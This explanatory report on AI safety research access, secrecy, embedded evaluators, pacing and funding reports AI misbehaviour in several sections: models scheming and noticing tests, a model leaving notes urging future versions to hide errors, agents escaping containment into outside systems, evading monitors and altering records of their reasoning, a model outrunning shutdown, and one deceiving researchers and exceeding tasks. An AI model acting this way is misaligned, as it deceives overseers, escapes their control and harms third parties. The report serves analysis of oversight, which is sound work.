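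## Research results and models held inside companies

Shared test logs make results easier to compare, but frontier developers often don't release theirs. Secrecy about results can lead to duplicated work. Outsiders may also lack access to the model, which can prevent them from repeating the developer's work or studying a failure at all.

### Levels of access

"Access" to a model can mean anything from a customer account to the full record of how a company trained it:

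| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | How often does the model help with harmful requests? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | How easily do its safeguards come off? |
| Internal activations | Read the model's hidden states | Does it represent something that it doesn't state? |
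| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Which parts of the network produce a behaviour? |
| Training data and checkpoints | Compare versions saved at different stages of training | When did a behaviour appear, and what encouraged it? |

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model sometimes deceives users. If she can only query it, she might find that it does so in 8% of her test conversations, but she can't tell whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. If she can fine-tune it, she can check whether a little extra training makes the deception much more common. Access to its activations would let her train a probe to detect deception, and access to its weights would let her disable parts of the network and see whether the deception stops.

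She would probably need checkpoints to find the cause. If the rate rose from 1% to 8% during reinforcement learning, she would look at which answers the training rewarded. If it was already 8% beforehand, she would look at the earlier training text.

Someone can have more of one kind of access to a model but less of another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released) can alter it freely but may know little about its training data. An evaluator inside a company might be able to query unfinished versions of a model without having access to its weights.

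OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. The researchers measured how often models covertly withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. An outsider with a customer account could have measured the rates before this training, but only OpenAI could retrain the models. The results also relied on reading the models' written reasoning. Some of the improvement may be misleading, because the retrained models may have become better at noticing when they were being tested.

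Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that outsiders study the training process through "training-run assessments". These would cover checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards for those attempts, and the developer's response to warning signs. Such assessments could help because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users asked for. A test of the finished model might detect this preference, but it wouldn't show how the preference changed during training.

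Some questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent its staff use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Researchers studying this need documents and conversations with staff, and having the model's weights wouldn't help much.

### What companies publish and withhold

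Companies publish some findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.

It's harder to tell how much research companies withhold, because outsiders can't count unpublished papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. This matches the former OpenAI employee's account of how internal review affects which projects people start. The embargo would delay other teams if it covered a paper containing a safety method they needed. But it was mainly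 meant to protect a commercial lead, and it isn't clear how many safety papers it has held up.

Companies also disclose little about training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. As evidence, it cites a general statement that the data come from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. That statement would be of little use to a researcher trying to trace a bad behaviour to the training text that caused it.

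A company may keep even the names of its outside testers confidential. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one company confirmed that it had used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named the American and British institutes and three private groups, and said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant".

Government testers usually get more access than the public does. OpenAI and others have given government researchers their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests), as CyberScoop reports. But testers can lack access at important moments. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own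 outside testers had confirmed the fix. A few months later, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes as a first for a major model.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons to keep research private. A rival can copy a better training method much faster than it could invent one, and the company that developed the method then loses its return on the work. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators could take such knowledge to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources.

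Sharing models and results also creates security risks. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so each additional person with access adds some risk. Some results, such as a list of prompts that reliably defeat a model's filters, would help people misuse it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both commercial sensitivity and usefulness to malicious actors as reasons not to publish everything relevant to safety.

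These reasons justify keeping some things secret, but not everything. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, but reporting that a probe failed on unfamiliar prompts usually isn't. Companies may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

The hardest cases involve information that has commercial value and also matters for safety. The rewards a company uses in training are part of how it makes a good product, and they are also the best evidence of whether training encourages deception. Reuters's sources describe disputes over this kind of overlap. A promise to share "safety information" while protecting trade secrets does not resolve them, because someone still has to decide whether the rewards count as safety information or trade secrets.

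### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who can't get access inside a company can download an open-weight model. This gives them the fourth level of access without anyone's permission, and they can publish whatever they find. Other teams can repeat the work on an identical copy years later, which is rarely possible with a commercial model that the company updates or retires.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months. This lag hardly matters for many research questions. If a probe fails on an open-weight model because it detects punctuation instead of harmful intent, researchers have probably learned something about probes in general.

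The lag matters more for failures that appear only in the strongest systems. It is also longer than four months when measured from the start of internal use. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the release. Outside researchers then get the open-weight model seven months after the company's staff began using the original. If a study takes another six months, its results arrive 13 months after internal use began.

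Models with similar capabilities can behave differently. Two models trained in very different ways can do equally well on a set of programming tasks, and one might still deceive its users much more often than the other. Open-weight models are therefore good substitutes for a company's own model when researchers are developing methods, but researchers can't use them to find out whether that company's monitoring works or what its model learned from the rewards used in training.

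### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly escaped the environments meant to contain them. Fladgate, a London law firm, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had confirmed such failures by September. In some cases the agents reached other organisations' live systems.

| Company | What the agents reached | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
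| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | 23 September, from the Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | US government websites | Summer | Late September, from OpenAI |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | By September |
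| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | By September |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The Associated Press dated the American incidents to the summer. Fladgate gives no dates for the failures at Google and Meta.

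The public learned about the Hugging Face case within days because the victim noticed and spoke up. The earliest Anthropic case and the Australian one took roughly three to four months to become public. Part of that time may have passed before the companies knew anything had happened, and better monitoring could shorten that part, but faster sharing can't.

Earlier sharing might have helped if the incidents had a common cause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by one outside testing firm, Irregular. If Anthropic had discovered its April incident quickly and told Meta and OpenAI in May, they could have checked their own tests with Irregular before the attack on Hugging Face. But Anthropic may not have known about the incident in May, and OpenAI might have decided that the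 warning didn't apply to it.

OpenAI's first-hand knowledge of one incident didn't prevent another. It had paused some training over the summer, but on 20 September, two months after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, an automatic shutdown mechanism failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it. OpenAI then paused more training. Nobody knows whether earlier warnings from other companies would have changed what happened in July.

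In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, and it is a serious weakness of testing only just before release. But an evaluator inside OpenAI might not have noticed the danger in time, since OpenAI's own staff had far more access and didn't prevent the attack. Apollo also has an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, because it has been preparing to do this kind of work.

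The investigation afterwards showed that access is of limited use without enough time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

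The public cases are probably a small part of what companies know. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. The two figures clearly rest on very different thresholds. Even a list of dates and types of failure, without technical details, would let outside researchers see which failures were common.

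### OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. It also presented these agreements as part of its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House.

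| Group | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
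| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety documents | A report that leaves out internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that staff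 can't settle.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and temporary workspace. It's less clear who pays for the staff of the other three groups. Goodfire sells an interpretability platform and will use it to help OpenAI find and fix problems in training runs. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

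Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot with a team of six. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, which lets readers know that something is missing even if they can't find out what.

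Critics think these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She also objected that evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Other staff, she said, might point out problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

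Apollo's doubts have grown since the announcement. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo could find nothing wrong and still not know whether OpenAI's models as a whole are safe.

### Anthropic and Google

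A month earlier, Anthropic announced its own arrangement, under which six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

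Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters's sources say Anthropic wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October, although the company disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

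METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI on very different terms, and its findings could help show how much access matters. If it finds serious problems at Anthropic that it would have missed without browsing widely, the case for giving it the same freedom at OpenAI would be stronger. The comparison will be imperfect because the companies' models and practices also differ.

Google doesn't appear to have announced embedded evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the nearest step, a trial of "double-blind" tests. The tests run in a cryptographically secure environment, so Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. In one biosecurity trial the secure computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

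This addresses the worry about training to the test well, since Google can't prepare for questions it never sees. It also lets evaluators use dangerous or classified questions without showing them to the company. But the evaluator still learns only how the model answers, and such a test can't cover checkpoints, training rewards or the monitoring of internal agents.

### How embedding differs from open research

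An embedded evaluator mostly checks a company's claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as a way to confirm claims about safety and protect against blind spots. A doctoral student with an unusual idea about why models deceive people has no obvious way to use these agreements. Other researchers also cannot easily repeat an embedded team's work, because the evidence stays inside the company.

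The agreements are also short. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Embedding could still reduce fragmentation if evaluators carried lessons from one company to another. A METR employee who had seen a monitoring failure at Anthropic would know to look for it at OpenAI, even without revealing secrets. But one measure the companies were discussing in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each evaluator would learn about only one company's failures.

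## Research time and the pace of more capable systems

The time saved by sharing results faster matters only if it determines whether a safety method is ready before the system that needs it. A six-month delay does no harm if the system is still a year away when the method is finished. The delay also makes no difference if the system would have come first even in a perfectly organised field.

### Splitting the work

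Some safety work is easy to divide among many people, who can run the same test on different models or try different versions of a training method. Other work has to be done in sequence. A team can't check whether a probe for deception works on unfamiliar prompts until somebody has trained the probe, and nobody can study why a model hides its mistakes until a model does so.

Computer engineers use a formula named after Gene Amdahl to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors, and the same arithmetic applies roughly to research groups. If n groups can split a share f of the work evenly, and the rest has to happen in order, then

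speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If groups can split 60% of the work, ten groups finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and a hundred groups finish about 2.46 times as fast. No number of groups can finish more than 2.5 times as fast, because the remaining 40% takes the same time however many groups there are.

Suppose a project of this kind would take one group 100 weeks, including 40 for steps that must be done in order. Ten groups could divide the other 60 weeks of work and finish the project in 46 weeks. If duplication wasted half of their effort on the divided work, they would need 52 weeks. If they duplicated nothing but spent a total of ten weeks waiting for each other's results, they would need 56. Slow communication therefore adds more time in this example than duplication does. Even without duplication or waiting, doubling the number of groups to 20 would save only three weeks.

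Nobody appears to have estimated f for AI safety, and it must vary a lot between problems. It is probably high for testing known jailbreaks and low for working out a theory of how goals form during training.

### Waiting for the previous step

Solving a safety problem might take four steps of six months each: finding a method, showing that it works on a small model, adapting it to a frontier model, and checking whether the frontier model can fool it. If each result reaches the next team immediately, the work takes 24 months. If each of the three later teams waits two months for the previous result, perhaps because of a company's internal review, it takes 30. With a six-month embargo at every handover, like the one Google DeepMind reportedly applies to some papers, it would take 42.

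The two-month waits change the outcome only if the system arrives between months 24 and 30. With or without them, the method would be late if a company started using the system internally in month 20, and ready if it started in month 36. Any claim that fragmentation will prevent researchers from solving a particular problem in time therefore depends on when the system will arrive.

Having many groups can still help with steps that must be done in order, if nobody knows which attempt will work. In the earlier example, five independent teams each have a 20% chance of success. If every attempt takes six months, they would need about nine months on average to find a solution, while a single team that keeps trying would need 30. Ideally, separate groups would try different approaches to such a problem and tell each other immediately when one works.

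Some research delays are avoidable, even if the order of the work looks necessary in hindsight. Researchers compared sparse autoencoders with random baselines a year after the discouraging practical tests, but they could presumably have done so two years earlier, since the comparison didn't depend on those tests.

### Whether a race leaves less time for safety

These examples treat the system's arrival date as fixed, but companies and governments can bring it forward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that doing so would leave less time for safety research. They write mainly about countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

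In a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the highest level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and capabilities research raises the frontier. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range, so the developer has to be able to stop when the frontier is about to exceed it. Much safety research depends on this ability, because a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a company that will release the model anyway.

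Their argument about time assumes that AI systems help with safety research. If a race makes development twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of models for only half as long before the next one replaces it. They therefore get less safety work out of each generation, and have done less in total by the time any given level of capability arrives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the objection that slowing AI development would slow safety research. On this view, researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over, and to use as assistants.

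Both sides can be right. Suppose, for example, that researchers produce one unit of safety work a month with the help of the first generation of AI systems, two with the second, four with the third, and so on.

| | New generation every 12 months | New generation every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done when generation 4 arrives | 84 units, in month 36 | 42 units, in month 18 |
| Safety work done by month 36 | 84 units, as generation 4 arrives | 378 units, as generation 7 arrives |

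Faster development produces far more safety work by a given date than slower development does, but only half as much before a given generation of models arrives. Which comparison matters depends on whether the danger grows with time or with capability. Capability is surely the better guide to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which favours Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument.

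But the calculation also assumes that researchers get twice as much out of a model by using it for twice as long. If they get nearly everything useful out of it in the first week, they lose very little when it is replaced sooner.

### Two days with automated researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers gives some idea of how quickly this happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first posted it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The later title is narrower and fits the experiment better, because all ten failures studied already had public benchmarks.

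For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It then repeated the process, with access to a shared forum and a ranking of everything the five had tried.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment failures and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the ideas of six experienced human researchers closed 20%. Across the seven failures for which humans submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

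The comparison favored the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human, so agents can be useful without being better than people.

The argument about shorter generations looks weak for problems like these, because a model that stays in use for three months instead of six still leaves time for dozens of two-day runs.

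The argument looks much stronger for other problems the study describes. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If a single test took three days, five agents would need three months to make 150 attempts, and if the model were replaced after six weeks, they would have time for only half of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because researchers get feedback on capability more easily.

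The researchers also ran a test closer to how companies might use such agents, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment score to 65% with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

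*Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses a plan that would repeat this step indefinitely, with each generation helping to show that the next one is safe. The plan requires finishing one assessment before starting the next, however many agents work on it. Each assessment also has to be right. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a company that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make similar mistakes, so a large body of their research could contain much less independent evidence than it appears to.

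### An experiment on sharing

The study of automated researchers includes a small experiment on fragmentation. The researchers reran the sycophancy work without the shared forum, so the five agents could no longer read one another's results. The share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the initial literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

The results each come from a single run, so they are weak evidence that sharing makes a research group about a third more productive. With the full setup, the agents scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, a difference as large as the apparent effect of the forum. Unlike human researchers, the agents also have no careers or trade secrets to protect, so they lose nothing by sharing.

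If the effect is real, it probably applies best to problems where everyone is trying to improve the same score. The agents benefited from copying each other's code, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. Giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers didn't help. These results would be a poor guide to problems that nobody has a promising technique for yet.

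More cooperation between agents may also have a drawback. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises another study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### How safety problems changed schedules in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its own work for safety reasons, which shows how much time a company is willing to give up.

| OpenAI's decision | Length of the delay | What followed |
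|---|---|---|
| Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| Hold back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run started |
| Pause training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Nearly two months until the next Astra release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

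The August decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have what OpenAI calls "critical" hacking abilities. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that these changes caused significant costs and delays, and that monitored models needed about 20% more computing power to run.

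The pause had a smaller effect on releases. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported that much of the work on Astra was still suspended when OpenAI announced the pause, but the company began releasing the model about two weeks later. Altman had said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The largest run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

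The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws as well as errors in how OpenAI had set up its services. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had uncovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the flaws that affected its production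 safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help, after the model deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* story. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. It replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The cancelled model was due sometime in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

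The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, less than half of one two-month wait in the four-step example. That was enough time to patch software, move work to safer environments and switch on more monitoring, but not enough for a research project that needs several results in sequence.

A pause can also interrupt safety research, because researchers lose access to the models they study and use as assistants. OpenAI tried to limit this in August by moving its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. If that shift outlasted the pause, it may have helped research more than the extra weeks did.

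### Calls to slow down together

During the summer, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a pause possible. They don't ask for a pause itself, though AFP described the statement as a call for a coordinated slowdown. They fear that companies will soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

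Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories don't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather companies design the arrangements voluntarily before the government gets involved.

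On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the embedded evaluators described earlier, he proposed that companies across the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, for which he wanted an antitrust waiver, and that countries cooperate. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier.

By December, only the proposal for evaluators had clearly changed what OpenAI and Anthropic do. There is little sign that they have agreed on a pace. In November, Bloomberg described them as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, and advertised that the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

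### Missing research or weak incentives

Companies may already know how to prevent many failures and choose not to, because safeguards cost money and take time. If so, a shortage of safety research may not be the main problem, and organising research better would produce more methods that companies don't use.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give this view considerable support in the report from the Singapore meeting. They argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science of child safety fairly mature, and see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. The meeting took place in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not judging that case.

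The way companies run models internally also supports the objection. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions and a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that models used inside companies often haven't been through much safety testing. Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name any.

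To find out the most damage a model could do, a company has to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Switching them off is a reason to keep the model in a more secure environment and watch it more closely. These precautions are familiar, and OpenAI introduced many of them within weeks of an attack that made the danger of going without them obvious. It is hard to believe that a lack of research had been holding OpenAI back.

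OpenAI once promised 20% of its secured computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

Companies are clearly under pressure. According to Liu, some of OpenAI's investors were unhappy in August that its quarterly revenue had grown by only 18%, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Some people online suspected that OpenAI's pause was marketing, or that other companies would copy it to excuse disappointing training runs, and outsiders had no way to check. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that rivals didn't have to follow OpenAI's example.

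Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this kind of situation with a simple game between two actors. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets only 1 because of the added danger. Each actor does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), even though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The numbers only illustrate how the outcomes rank, and that ranking could be wrong. If a joint race were likely to end in a catastrophe worse than losing, it would be worth less than 0, and racing would no longer be the better choice in every case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that actors can influence whether their rivals race, for example through cooperation.

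If incentives are the bottleneck, fragmentation of research explains little. Even if all safety researchers worked in one laboratory, they would give their results to managers who had the same rivals and investors as before, because several AI developers would still be competing.

Fragmentation could still make the incentives worse. Outsiders who can't see how a company runs its models can't show that it left out a known safeguard, so the company faces fewer consequences for leaving it out. Known fixes may also fail to reach the people who need them. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February but didn't release a new version then, because no one yet knew it was a security problem. That explains the delay better than missing research or bad incentives do.

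The incentives objection also goes too far if it implies that the science is finished. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. Sam Manning, another GovAI researcher, says the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to modify the records of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable", and even a company with perfect incentives would need better tools. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that one of the most urgent research priorities is developing tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested.

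The case of GPT-6.1 Astra could support either view. Cancelling it cost OpenAI money, so incentives didn't stop the company from holding back a model it considered unsafe. It is less clear what changed before GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have applied known methods more thoroughly or found a better way to keep an agent within its instructions. Every other developer of AI agents could use a new method, but whether they get it depends on what OpenAI publishes.

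## How funding divides or joins the field

Whether people outside the companies can develop such methods depends largely on who funds them and on what terms. Donors can bring scattered researchers together by funding shared tools or a common goal, or drive them apart by making them compete for small grants.

### Who pays

The leading developers don't publish their safety budgets, so any figure for their spending is a guess. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies. If each costs $1 million a year, those companies spend about $373 million a year on safety, not including computing power. Nonprofits struggle to compete for the same people. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that staff at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to a large AI company.

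Donors disclose more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a nonprofit that runs a funding platform, gives these estimates for the largest ones:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Progress by 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | About $527m in listed or announced grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Over $130m close to final in June; no list of recipients |
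| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | No total; the target came from a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | No total; the target is an upper limit and covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Over $60m "mobilized" by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | $63m recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | No list of recipients |
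| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No total |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its public lists show $287 million in grants for 2026. Three grants it has announced but not listed, including $160 million to a safety organisation called Resolution, bring the total to $527 million, just over half of the planned $1 billion. Not all of this money has been spent, because one of the three grants pays for two years of work at Redwood Research.

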